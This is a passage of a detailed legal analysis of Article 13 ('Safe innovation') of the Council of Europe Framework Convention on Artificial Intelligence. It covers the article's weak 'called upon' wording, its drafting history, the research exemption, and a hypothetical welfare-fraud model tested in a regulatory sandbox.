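# The safe innovation principle in the Council of Europe AI Framework Convention (Article 13)

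## What Article 13 says and how far it binds states

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, although all EU members belong to it. On 17 May 2024, the foreign ministers of its member states adopted a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in Strasbourg, the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World reported. Its full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". Article 13, headed "Safe innovation", invites states to enable developers to build and test AI systems under the supervision of a public authority.

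The best-known arrangement of this kind is the regulatory sandbox, a time-limited scheme in which a regulator supervises and advises a firm or public body while it tests a new product. A company might try a diagnostic tool on a few hundred patients for six months while the data protection authority reviews how the company handles their records. Some schemes also relax certain rules during the test, while others offer only advice.

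A framework convention lays down general principles and leaves the detail to each state's own law or to later agreements. As a result, the treaty addresses states and its provisions do not apply directly, according to a May 2025 statement by the Swiss government, available on datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law. A company in Geneva, for example, could not go to court to claim a place in a sandbox under Article 13.

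The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) negotiated the treaty between 2022 and 2024. According to the Explanatory Report, the official commentary published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), the member states, the EU and eleven other states took part, including the United States, Japan and Canada. 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The ministers had told the committee to produce a binding instrument "conducive to innovation", so the theme of Article 13 was in its mandate from the start.

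### Status of the treaty

The Framework Convention is not yet in force. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories: fifteen member states of the Council of Europe, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A signatory must ratify the Convention to become a Party, and by October 2026 only the EU had done so. The European Parliament consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

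Article 30 requires five signatories to ratify the treaty before it can take effect, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe (Council of Europe, 2024, English text). The EU counts towards the five but not the three, so four more ratifications are necessary. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, the first Parties would be bound from 1 May. Nobody had ratified the treaty by November 2025, so the websites that give that month as its date of entry into force are wrong.

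No EU member state has signed separately. Unless some do, the three ratifications required from Council of Europe member states will have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Switzerland was still working towards ratification in September 2026, when a conference in Zurich discussed its path, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

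### The wording, phrase by phrase

In the official bilingual text (Council of Europe, 2024), Article 13 is a single sentence. Its opening clause states the aim of fostering innovation "while avoiding adverse impacts" on the three things the treaty protects: human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The words "while avoiding" make the second part of the aim a condition on the first, and nothing in the sentence suggests that a state may accept some harm to rights in exchange for more innovation. The opening clause creates no duty by itself, but it guides how to interpret the rest of the sentence.

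Under Article 13's operative phrase, each Party "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" the setting up of certain arrangements. To be "called upon" is to be urged, and the expression occurs nowhere else in the treaty.

The word "enable" softens the request further, because a state can enable a sandbox without running one. It could, for instance, pass a law giving its data protection authority or medical regulator the power to set one up. The Explanatory Report supports this reading, since it refers to enabling the authorities in each sector to set up such environments. On the wording alone, a state would have done what Article 13 suggests even if its regulator never used the power.

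"As appropriate" leaves each Party to judge whether, where and when to act. The French version, which is equally authentic, uses *le cas échéant*, roughly "should the case arise". This also leaves the judgement to the Party, but it is perhaps slightly more conditional than the English because it depends on whether an occasion exists at all.

Article 13 provides for states to enable "controlled environments" for developing, experimenting with and testing AI systems. The treaty does not define this term; Article 2 defines only "artificial intelligence system". The only firm feature is that the work takes place under the supervision of the Party's competent authorities, meaning whichever public bodies domestic law puts in charge. A company's private test laboratory would therefore fall outside the description if no authority supervised it. The article does not specify how close the supervision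 must be, who may apply, how long a test may last or whether any rules may be relaxed during it.

### "Called upon" beside "shall"

Article 13 closes Chapter III, which contains the treaty's principles. Set beside its neighbours, its verb stands out.

| Article | Principle | What each Party does |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | "shall adopt or maintain measures to respect" |
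| 8 | Transparency and oversight | "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" |
| 9 | Accountability and responsibility | "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" |
| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | "shall adopt or maintain measures with a view to ensuring" |
| 11 | Privacy and personal data protection | "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" |
| 12 | Reliability | "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote" |
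| 13 | Safe innovation | "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" |

Article 13 is weaker than Article 12 because it omits "shall". Both articles contain "as appropriate", but under Article 12 a Party still has to take measures, though it may choose which ones suit. The French text follows the same pattern. Under Articles 7 to 11 a Party *adopte ou maintient* measures, in the present tense that French treaties use for obligations, but under Article 13 it *est appelée à permettre* ("is called upon to enable"). The weaker verb was deliberate, since it appears in both languages and the first drafts had contained a duty here.

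Under Article 6, each Party "shall implement" the general common principles in Chapter III, including Article 13, in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system. Article 1(2) also obliges Parties to take appropriate measures to give effect to the treaty's provisions, without excepting any. One could argue from this that the "shall" in Article 6 applies to Article 13, and that every Party must set up some kind of controlled environment.

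That argument probably reads too much into Article 6. If Article 6 turned every sentence in the chapter into a full obligation, the negotiators' change of verb to "called upon" would have no effect. It is more natural to read Article 6 as requiring Parties to implement each principle as worded. Because Article 13 is worded as an invitation, Parties would have to consider in good faith whether supervised testing would be useful, and remove legal obstacles where it would be. The Explanatory Report fits either reading. Its commentary on Article 6 treats the principles as "overarching requirements", which sounds strict, but adds that states can apply them flexibly. On Article 13, the drafters wrote only that Parties "should seek to promote and foster innovation" that respects rights, democracy and the rule of law.

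A Party would therefore not be in breach merely because it had no AI sandbox. Other Parties could not fault a Party for opening a scheme in finance but not in health care, or for relying on one that existed before the treaty. A Party that had never considered whether it needed a scheme would be more open to complaint, because it could hardly claim to have implemented the principle at all. Even then, the complaint would be weak, and a short official paper explaining why no scheme was needed might be enough to answer it.

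The binding articles do apply, however, when harm occurs inside a scheme. Suppose a police force tests a face-matching system on passers-by, under official supervision but with no legal basis and no way for anyone to complain. The state would have to answer for this under Article 4 on human rights, Article 11 on privacy and Article 14 on remedies. It could not rely on the treaty's research exemption, which does not cover tests that could interfere with rights. Nor could it argue that Article 13 let it suspend people's rights for the sake of innovation, because Article 21 rules out reading any part of the treaty as a limit on rights guaranteed by other laws or treaties.

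Testing is also less optional than Article 13 might suggest. Article 16 requires each Party to have measures for identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems, and these must, where appropriate, require testing before first use and after significant changes. A state that declines to offer a sandbox must therefore still address testing. The Swiss justice ministry's working papers for a consultation on the treaty, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (Bundesamt für Justiz, 2025), describe Article 16 as an obligation to create a framework for managing risks and impacts. They list innovation and research as the last of nine themes for discussion.

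### What the official commentary adds

The Explanatory Report states in its opening lines that it is not an authoritative interpretation, though it may help readers understand the treaty. It is still the main guide to Article 13 because the article is so short.

Paragraph 90 describes "controlled environments" or "frameworks" for development, training, live experimentation and testing under the authorities' direct supervision. The treaty itself does not mention training or live experimentation, or require supervision to be direct. According to the same paragraph, the purpose is to address quality, privacy, other human rights concerns, security and safety early in a project, because developers can deal effectively with certain risks only at the design stage.

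In paragraph 92, the drafters leave the details to each Party, citing the variety of legal systems and regulatory traditions among the negotiating states. They name regulatory sandboxes as one approach and also mention special regulatory guidance and no-action letters. A no-action letter is a regulator's written statement that it will not take enforcement action over an activity described in the letter.

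This list stretches the article's wording a good deal. A no-action letter is not an environment in any ordinary sense, and the regulator need not supervise anything after sending it. Guidance alone does not create a controlled environment. If such instruments count, a state can follow Article 13 without any official watching a test, which is hard to reconcile with the "direct supervision" in paragraph 90. Paragraphs 90 and 92 are more consistent if guidance and letters accompany a supervised test rather than replace it, but the drafters did not say so. A Party that relied on letters alone would have some support in paragraph 92, but the commentary is not binding and the treaty's own wording supports that reading less.

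Parties can choose what form a regime under Article 13 takes, but it must avoid harming human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Paragraph 92 thus treats the second half of the article's opening aim as a requirement, although setting up a regime remains voluntary. Article 13 has the most legal substance on this point when read with the binding articles on rights, because a state that opens a controlled environment has to answer for what happens there.

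### The choice over private actors

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For example, it covers a city that uses software to assess benefit claims and the contractor that runs the software. How far it applies to other private companies depends on a choice that each state makes under Article 3.

For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) sets a looser rule. Each Party must address the risks and impacts, either by applying the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may amend the declaration at any time. The Explanatory Report states that the second option need not involve new legislation, and that administrative or even voluntary measures may be enough. The drafters expected the approaches of states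 that choose this option to develop as their regulation of the private sector evolved.

Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that one has to understand the treaty as a product of the Council of Europe. Stoyanova connects the treaty's coverage of public authorities and private actors with the setting of the negotiations.

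The Treaty Database lists three declarations so far. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors, as will the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures.

The choice matters for Article 13 because the article belongs to Chapter III. If a start-up in Norway sells CV-screening software to private employers, the invitation to enable controlled environments would extend to its work once the treaty binds Norway. Ukraine has undertaken to address the risks such a firm creates, but not to apply Article 13 to it. Ukraine could still admit such firms to a sandbox as a matter of national policy.

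### Reporting and review

Under Article 24, each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties, a body of state representatives, within two years of becoming a Party and periodically after that. The report covers what the Party has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address risks from private actors. A Party could include its controlled environments, but no provision requires it to. Much will depend on the report's format, which the Conference cannot decide until the treaty enters into force. After that, the Conference has twelve months to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus.

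The Conference can discuss problems in implementing the treaty and recommend how to interpret it. It could, for example, advise on whether a no-action letter counts as a controlled environment. Its recommendations would not be legally binding, but the Explanatory Report says Parties should take them into account in good faith. The treaty sets no timetable for meetings. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes the Conference when necessary, and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks.

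No court enforces the Framework Convention. If two Parties disagree about its meaning, Article 29 directs them to negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including the Conference of the Parties. People harmed in a supervised trial in a Council of Europe member state could bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights, but only under the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. A firm would have no comparable way to challenge its country's lack of a sandbox.

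Closer scrutiny may come from inside each country. Article 26 requires every Party to establish or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance with the treaty's obligations. The Party must ensure that this mechanism acts independently and impartially and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Article 13 sets no such conditions for the authority that supervises a controlled environment. A state could give both jobs to the same regulator, which would then have to judge impartially the effects of tests it had admitted and advised on.

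## How the drafts changed from 2022 to 2024

The idea of supervised testing predates the treaty's first draft. Before the CAI existed, a preparatory committee, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), worked out what a treaty on AI might contain. It adopted its conclusions at a meeting that ended on 2 December 2021, and they appear in the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). CAHAI recommended a provision "encouraging" states to establish regulatory sandboxes supervised by a national regulator. Tests there would have to comply with the Council of Europe's data protection convention, the new treaty and any other applicable standards.

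CAHAI never proposed a duty. The CAI's chair introduced one in 2022, and the negotiators abandoned it in the second half of 2023. The adopted article is close to the 2021 recommendation but omits the reference to data protection.

The ministers' request for a treaty "conducive to innovation" did not amount to a duty either. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, quotes their mandate, which does not mention sandboxes. A treaty could have met the request simply by keeping its requirements for developers light.

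### The article in five versions

Article 13 went through four drafts before the final text. The CAI's chair proposed the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 30 June 2022 and replaced it in January 2023 with the *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) followed the committee's first reading, and the *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains the results of the second. In March 2024 the CAI agreed the text in the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). The ministers adopted the article that May with the same wording as the March text.

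| Version | Duty | Aim | Activities | "Regulatory" environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 30 June 2022, Article 5(7) | Parties "shall" ensure that one "is available" | Encourage research and foster innovation | Testing | Yes |
| Revised zero draft, 6 January 2023, Article 17 | Each Party "shall" provide for its establishment | Encourage research and foster innovation | Testing | Yes |
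| Working draft, 7 July 2023, Article 12 | Each Party "shall provide for" one | Avoid harm from the testing | Testing for research and innovation | Yes |
| Draft, 18 December 2023, Article 13 | Each Party "is encouraged to" and "is called upon to" | Foster innovation while avoiding harm | "Testing" or "development and experimentation" | In brackets |
| Final text, 2024, Article 13 | Each Party "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | Foster innovation while avoiding harm | Developing, experimenting and testing | No |

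### The duty in the first two drafts

In the zero draft, supervised testing was the seventh of ten items in a single article on principles. The article began with "Parties shall", and item seven obliged them to ensure that "a controlled regulatory environment" for testing was available to providers and users of AI systems. Users included public bodies, so a state that admitted software companies but excluded hospitals or town councils would arguably not have met this obligation. The wording was stricter than for items that required Parties only to "strive to ensure" public discussion of AI and to "encourage and promote" digital skills.

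The stated purpose of item seven was to encourage research and foster innovation. It did not mention human rights, but the items on privacy, equality and liability would have protected people during tests because they covered the design and development of AI systems.

The revised zero draft gave the subject its own article, headed "Principle of Safe Innovation", though the aim was still only to encourage research and innovation. The duty became slightly looser. Previously, each Party had to ensure that a test environment was available; now it had to provide for the establishment of one, in accordance with its domestic law. A law empowering a regulator to open a sandbox might have satisfied the new wording but not the old. The phrase about domestic law also appeared in the articles on equality, transparency and safety, so it probably had little to do with sandboxes in particular.

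Neither draft is good evidence of what states were willing to accept, because both were the chair's proposals and negotiations had barely started. Global Partners Digital (2022), a civil society organisation with observer status at the CAI, reported that in September 2022 the European Commission asked for more time to align the treaty with the AI Act, which in effect stopped EU member states from negotiating individually. The EU agreed a negotiating mandate that November. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews, dates the start of serious talks to spring 2023.

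### The sandbox webinar and the July 2023 draft

The CAI finished its first reading at a plenary meeting from 31 May to 2 June 2023. On the first day its secretariat held a one-hour webinar on sandboxes. The Council of Europe's announcement of the webinar, *AI Sandboxes* (2023), describes sandboxes as closed test environments that offer companies "a reduced regulatory burden or expedited regulatory decisions". No draft of the article mentions relaxing rules or speeding up decisions.

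The panellists came from the Spanish government, the Norwegian data protection authority, the canton of Zurich and Open Loop, a Meta project. The organisers wanted them to consider the risks and costs of sandboxes as well as the advantages, but the panel included no civil society group and nobody representing the people on whom developers might test their systems. The committee's note on the meeting, the Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), mentions the webinar but reports no conclusions from it.

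The panel had no obvious influence on the next draft. Five weeks later the chair proposed an article that was more cautious about testing. Article 12 of the July draft was still titled "Safe innovation" and still required each Party to provide a test environment, but it no longer aimed to encourage innovation. The environment's purpose was to avoid adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the testing itself.

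The new wording may also have restricted developers. Under the earlier drafts, a state had to make a test environment available, but developers could choose whether to use it. The July article began "When testing artificial intelligence systems for research and innovation", which could mean that all such tests had to take place in a controlled environment. A university trying out a tutoring system in schools would then have needed official supervision. The sentence is badly constructed, though, and read literally it has the state doing the testing, so the duty would cover only the state's own trials.

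In the July version, an asterisk marks Article 12 as a proposal that the committee had not yet discussed. This version, like the two before it, was therefore the chair's text and not an agreement between states.

### How "shall" disappeared

The decisive change came in the second reading, between July and December 2023, when the drafters removed "shall" from the article on safe innovation. At the end of the first reading, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) had listed the content and level of detail of the obligations among the questions still open, in *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*.

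The December article is hard to read because it runs together two expressions, "is encouraged to" and "is called upon to". It also contains several phrases in square brackets, which usually mark wording that negotiators have not settled. They had yet to choose between "provide for" and "enable, as appropriate, the establishment of", and between "testing" and "development and experimentation". The word "regulatory" was also in brackets. Under any of these options, the article would have been an invitation rather than a requirement.

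The December wording of the aim combined the chair's earlier versions. It reintroduced innovation, which states should foster "while avoiding adverse impacts" on rights, democracy and the rule of law. This limit applied to innovation generally, whereas the July draft had mentioned only harm caused by testing.

For the final text, the negotiators chose the weaker wording for the verb, "enable, as appropriate", and the wider option for activities, which covers development, experimentation and testing. They also deleted the word "regulatory". The Explanatory Report does not explain the deletion, but it is consistent with the report's mention of guidance and no-action letters, neither of which requires a separate set of rules.

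Negotiators loosened other articles in these months too, but those on privacy, accountability and reliability all kept "shall", so a general softening of the treaty does not fully explain the change. One provision became stronger. In July the chair proposed that each Party be "called upon" to adopt special measures against inequality. By December the wording was "undertakes to adopt", which is a commitment, and "called upon" appeared in the article on safe innovation instead.

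The reason may have been practical. The drafters left the details to each Party because legal systems vary, and that variety would also have made a duty awkward, since some states would have had to create a kind of scheme their regulators had never run.

### Who wanted the change

The drafts do not identify which delegation proposed any wording, and this is difficult to find out because states negotiated in a drafting group closed to observers. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had requested this arrangement to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Ævarsdóttir, who could attend only the plenary meetings, objected that the group had settled some compromises, particularly on scope, too late for the plenary to examine them properly.

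The available evidence on individual states' positions concerns the treaty as a whole rather than Article 13 specifically. According to Statewatch, the UK's comments on the zero draft stressed innovation and the need to avoid unnecessary burdens on companies. British officials wrote these "initial official-level views" while the country was between governments, so the comments may not have reflected settled policy.

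Hoxtell found that the United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the UK, pressed for a treaty that many states could join, with flexibility above all on obligations for the private sector. The European Commission and many EU governments also put wide participation ahead of ambition, which they could do because the AI Act would bind EU members to more detailed rules even without the treaty. A weaker Article 13 would have suited both camps, but that is not evidence that either proposed it.

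Japan's support for webinars is also a weak clue. The Council of Europe's *Webinars* lists an event called "AI and Sandboxes" that Japan supported, but Japan also supported events on risk management and the environment.

### From "any research" to an exemption

The treaty's coverage of research narrowed over the same period. In 2021, CAHAI had recommended that AI research generally be free, with due regard for safety and full compliance with human rights standards. It also wanted negotiators to consider letting states ban research and development on certain systems that posed an unacceptable risk.

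Two of the zero draft's ten principles covered "any research". They required it to be compatible with the core values of democratic societies and to respect sustainability, solidarity and the environment. Most of the other principles applied only to design, development and application. The item on test environments mentioned research only as something to encourage. In the revised zero draft, the chair removed the phrase "any research" without adding an exemption. The treaty would still have covered much research, because it applied to AI systems from the design stage onwards if they were used in contexts that raised issues of human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

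The first exemption appeared in July 2023, again as a proposal by the chair. It left research and development outside the treaty unless someone tested or used the system in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This complemented the July version of the article on safe innovation, since harmless laboratory work would be exempt while riskier tests would remain within the treaty and take place under supervision. The chair may have designed the two provisions to work together, but the draft contains no statement of this.

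The December draft contained three options:

- Option A kept the July exemption.
- Option B had a similar exemption, but under one version of its wording researchers would lose it if they designed or developed a system in a way that could interfere with rights. Since AI research consists largely of designing and developing systems, this exception could have swallowed much of the exemption. An alternative sentence brought research into the treaty outright where it formed part of designing, developing or using an AI system.
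- Option C had no exemption. It provided instead that nothing in the treaty should prevent research and development that complied with a Party's domestic law.

If a public laboratory had been building software to infer emotions from faces but had not yet tried it on anyone, option A would have left its work outside the treaty. The stricter wording of option B would probably have covered it. Under option C, the treaty could have applied but would not have stopped the work as long as national law allowed it.

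Each option also dealt with private companies, so support for one of them is weak evidence of a delegation's view of research. Ævarsdóttir preferred option A because it covered both public and private actors. Supporting it also meant accepting its research exemption, which may or may not have been part of its appeal.

The final exemption is closest to option A, with two additions. It applies only to systems "not yet made available for use", so research on a product already on the market is not exempt. It also applies "without prejudice to Article 13", so the invitation to enable controlled environments extends to otherwise exempt research.

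### What observers asked for

Observers commented at length on the treaty but hardly at all on this article. Global Partners Digital's *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) welcomed safe innovation, among other principles, in April 2023, when the draft still contained a duty. The organisation criticised the definitions, the exclusion of national defence, the lack of banned uses and the possibility that states might later gain the right to opt out of provisions, but it did not object to the article's lack of any condition on human rights.

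Industry's main recorded contribution came earlier, in a 2021 public consultation with over 200 participants. Most of them supported a binding treaty. Hoxtell reports that a smaller number, particularly from companies and the technical community, feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation or fail to keep up with the technology. Some respondents preferred rules for individual sectors, or thought that voluntary self-regulation could supplement or replace binding rules. These arguments were about how strict the whole treaty should be, so they would support a light Article 13, but they were not requests for sandboxes.

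By March 2024 the main dispute was over the treaty's scope. In an open letter, civil society groups and experts urged the negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also opposed limiting the treaty to public authorities. It warned that very general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead states to apply the treaty differently. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions criticised phrases such as "where appropriate". The criticism of vague language fits Article 13 well, but neither body singled out the article in the statements that Ævarsdóttir quotes.

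In April 2024, Amnesty International urged the Assembly to reject "blanket exemptions" for national security, defence, and research and development. The word "blanket" fits the research exemption less well than the other two, because the treaty still covers tests that could interfere with rights.

Ævarsdóttir proposed eleven amendments to the agreed text, on subjects such as national security, the environment and human review of decisions. None would have changed Article 13 or the research exemption. She criticised the phrase "as appropriate" but took her examples from other articles. She explicitly linked only one proposal to safe innovation, which was to restore the December draft's article on whistleblowers. She argued that employees who reported misconduct by AI developers or public bodies would help to put principles such as safe innovation into practice. The adopted treaty contains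 no article on whistleblowers.

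## Whether supervised testing reconciles innovation with rights: the legal arguments

The treaty's drafters believed that supervised testing could serve both innovation and rights, and they gave their reasons in the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, mainly in paragraphs 91 and 93.

### The drafters' case

Paragraph 91 begins with the point that some careful developers, including those with a public interest mission, cannot go ahead until they are reasonably sure that a system will do no harm. For example, a public hospital with a new tool for spotting sepsis needs to try it somewhere like a ward to find out whether it works, but cannot responsibly do so by switching it on across its wards. In a controlled environment, the hospital could try the tool on a few patients while doctors checked every alert and an authority supervised the test.

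The drafters add that innovation is "path dependent", because new systems build on earlier ones. If a speech-recognition model mishears regional accents, an emergency-call system built on it may inherit the fault, and a careful developer may be unable to use the model at all. Catching the fault early would help even developers who had never entered a sandbox, provided they heard about it. But Article 13 does not require anyone to publish test results. Article 25(2) requires Parties to exchange useful information about risks, including those that arise in research, but only "as appropriate" and only with each other.

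Their last argument is about competition. Innovation "may be shaped as much by regulation as by the absence of it", and a state that gives responsible developers nowhere to work may leave the field to "more reckless approaches". But a reckless firm can stay outside a voluntary sandbox. Binding rules would still restrain it, so this argument supports the duties on risk in Article 16 at least as much as Article 13.

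Some legal scholars defend the wider idea behind this case, that regulation and innovation are compatible. Hernández Ramos (2025), in *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention*, calls the choice between them a false dichotomy, kept alive by people who want no conditions on how they exploit the technology. Hernández Ramos was chairing the CAI when the article appeared, so this defence comes from inside the institution. Parona (2025), in *The CoE Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act*, observes that both laws try to combine innovation with rights, and finds this unsurprising because their memberships overlap and the EU took part in the negotiations. Both papers discuss the treaty as a whole, and even if regulation and innovation are compatible, it does not follow that sandboxes make them so.

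As Stoyanova recounts, CAHAI warned in a 2020 feasibility study that rigid rules might obstruct innovation, but also that developers might hold back if they were unsure what the law required. A sandbox could reduce this uncertainty because a developer can ask the regulator what the law requires before committing to a design.

### Six claimed benefits

Paragraph 93 lists six advantages of controlled environments and similar arrangements.

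| Claimed benefit | What the drafters expect | What would test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection of risk | Realistic tests reveal problems before wide release | Whether supervised tests find faults that firms' own tests miss |
| Shared knowledge | Firms, regulators and others learn from one another, and innovators gain legal certainty | Whether participants pass on what they learn |
| Regulatory learning | Evidence from tests helps authorities interpret, apply or adjust the rules | Whether rules or guidance change as a result |
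| Trial of rules | Regulators try different approaches and evaluate them | Whether anyone makes a sound comparison |
| Public confidence | People see that regulators are overseeing AI | Whether trust rises, and whether the systems deserve it |
| Help for small firms | Working closely with regulators makes compliance easier | Whether small firms gain places and benefit from them |

All six claims are mainly empirical, and the drafters cite no studies for them. Legal certainty is partly a question of law, because it depends on whether an authority's assurances bind anyone else. If a data protection authority approves a recruitment tool, a court hearing a discrimination claim may still find the tool unlawful.

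Some of the claims look doubtful on their face. The drafters write that informal guidance can provide an environment simulating real-world conditions, but it is hard to picture how. Public confidence is a benefit only if the systems deserve it. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports critics' fear that the AI Act's sandboxes will create a façade of regulatory legitimacy. These critics also question whether small firms have the legal expertise to apply and to cope with continuing oversight, which is nearly the opposite of the drafters' sixth claim.

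CybeRights (2026), a policy note on the AI Act, concludes that sandboxes will fulfil their promise only if authorities design them for regulatory learning. Article 13 leaves each Party to decide whether to do so.

### Where the research exemption stops

The research exemption in Article 3(3) of the Council of Europe's treaty text (2024) does not cover testing that has the "potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is a low threshold. The same expression appears in Article 3(1), where Stoyanova points out that it sets no minimum severity or standard of causation. A test may therefore fall outside the exemption even if nobody has yet come to harm.

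The exemption is "without prejudice" to Articles 13 and 25(2). It had to preserve Article 13 because that article concerns developing, experimenting and testing, which are largely the activities that the exemption removes from the treaty. Without this wording, Article 13's invitation would not have extended to a laboratory that wanted supervision from the start, before its work posed any risk to rights.

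The other articles have no such protection. Whether they apply depends on what a test could do to people, not on whether an official supervises it. A sandbox therefore neither brings harmless research under the articles on privacy or equality nor exempts a risky test from them.

In an ordinary laboratory, the developer will usually decide whether a test could interfere with rights, and has an interest in deciding that it could not. In a controlled environment, the authority can check that decision. This is perhaps the best legal reason for extending Article 13 to research that is otherwise exempt from the Convention, although the drafters do not mention it.

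The exemption is also partial. According to the Explanatory Report, exempt research should still comply with human rights law, domestic law and recognised ethical standards (paragraph 33). Once a system becomes available for use, it must in principle comply with the treaty, including in how developers designed it (paragraph 34). A team that kept no record of its training data during the exempt phase could find it difficult to show that its system complies.

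### A welfare-fraud model in two stages

Suppose a city in a country bound by the treaty wants to use a model to score welfare claims for likely fraud. The treaty applies to the city and its contractors, whatever the country has declared about private companies.

In the first stage, analysts invent 50,000 claims, including some fraudulent ones, and test how many of the frauds the model finds. No real person's benefits depend on the result, and the model is not yet available for use. The research exemption probably applies, so Articles 10, 11, 14 and 16 impose no duties on this work. Article 13's invitation still covers it, and existing human rights and data protection law still applies.

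However, analysts often create synthetic records by imitating real ones. If someone could recognise a real claimant in a synthetic record, the test could interfere with privacy and the treaty would apply from the start. Synthetic records may also reproduce old prejudices. If past investigators concentrated on single mothers, the model may learn to suspect them too. The city would have to deal with that bias before using the model.

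In the second stage, the city enters a sandbox run by the data protection authority. The model scores 2,000 current claims, and investigators visit the 100 households with the highest scores. The test can now affect people's privacy, income and equal treatment, so it is no longer exempt, even though the model is still a prototype. The treaty places the following duties on the state, which must have measures in place that reach the city's test:

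- **Non-discrimination (Article 10).** The measures must aim to ensure that the test respects equality. Biased training data is an obvious danger, but the drafters also warn of automation bias, where officials trust a score over their own judgement.
- **Privacy (Article 11).** The measures must protect claimants' personal data and provide effective safeguards. The authority's presence does not by itself give the city a legal basis for using the files.
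- **Remedies (Article 14).** Claimants need accessible and effective remedies if the test violates their rights, including a way to complain. If the model could significantly affect rights, the city must document relevant information about it and, where appropriate, make this available to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for them to contest a decision that the model made or substantially informed.
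- **Risk assessment (Article 16).** The assessment must consider the severity and probability of harm, continue throughout the test and, where appropriate, include claimants' perspectives. The drafters also mention reversibility. The city can repay a benefit that it wrongly stopped, but it may not be able to undo an eviction that followed.

Remedies are probably the weakest of these protections. Stoyanova objects that the treaty does not settle who decides whether an effect is "significant" or whether a system "substantially informed" a decision. Human rights law, by contrast, generally requires a remedy even for minor interferences. The treaty also contains no clear duty to tell people that an authority is using the system. The drafters allow exceptions to transparency for important public interests, and the city might argue that explaining its scores would help fraudsters, but claimants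 cannot contest a score they never learn of.

The city could also add an intermediate stage in which the model scores the 2,000 real claims but officials do not see the results. This stage would still use personal data, so the duties on privacy and risk would very probably apply, but no claimant would lose money or receive a visit because of a score.

### What the invitation adds

States have never needed a treaty to set up sandboxes. Article 13 only calls upon them to enable controlled environments, so one can fairly object that it adds little.

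This is correct as far as duties to open sandboxes go. Article 13's more useful contribution is the condition that testing should avoid adverse impacts on rights. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the Court had not yet ruled on harm from an AI system. A person harmed in a supervised test could cite Article 13 as evidence of what European states consider acceptable, though the Court would not have to follow it.

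Stoyanova defends the treaty's general principles on similar grounds, arguing that they can guide the development of more specific human rights standards. But she does not analyse the safe innovation principle. Her defence fits dignity or privacy better than safe innovation, because those articles concern people's entitlements, while Article 13 mainly concerns what regulators may set up.

### Risks that people did not choose

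A developer applies to enter a sandbox, but the people it tests its system on may have no say. The Regulatory Review raises this problem for health care and employment, where individuals bear the consequences of a failed test. Article 13 does not mention consent, compensation or a right to withdraw.

Supporters can reply that without a sandbox, the developer might release the system to everyone. A supervised test on 2,000 people would expose fewer people to harm and make faults easier to catch. This argument works if the developer would otherwise have released the system. If the city would never have used its fraud model without the sandbox, the test exposes claimants to a risk they would not otherwise have faced.

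Consent is only a partial answer. Someone who depends on welfare may feel unable to refuse, and the city would learn little from a fraud test limited to volunteers. Article 7, on dignity and autonomy, may offer a better answer. CAHAI's feasibility study proposed that people should in principle be able to refuse AI-informed decisions that could significantly affect their lives. The treaty contains no such right, but Stoyanova argues that dignity and autonomy could support one in certain contexts. She does not discuss sandboxes, but a live test of an unproven system seems like a suitable context. The city could respect such a right by letting claimants choose an ordinary assessment without penalty.

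### Regulators and the firms they advise

A regulator that has advised a firm for six months may find it hard to conclude that the product should not go ahead. Its staff have put time and effort into the project and may have come to see the project's problems as the firm does.

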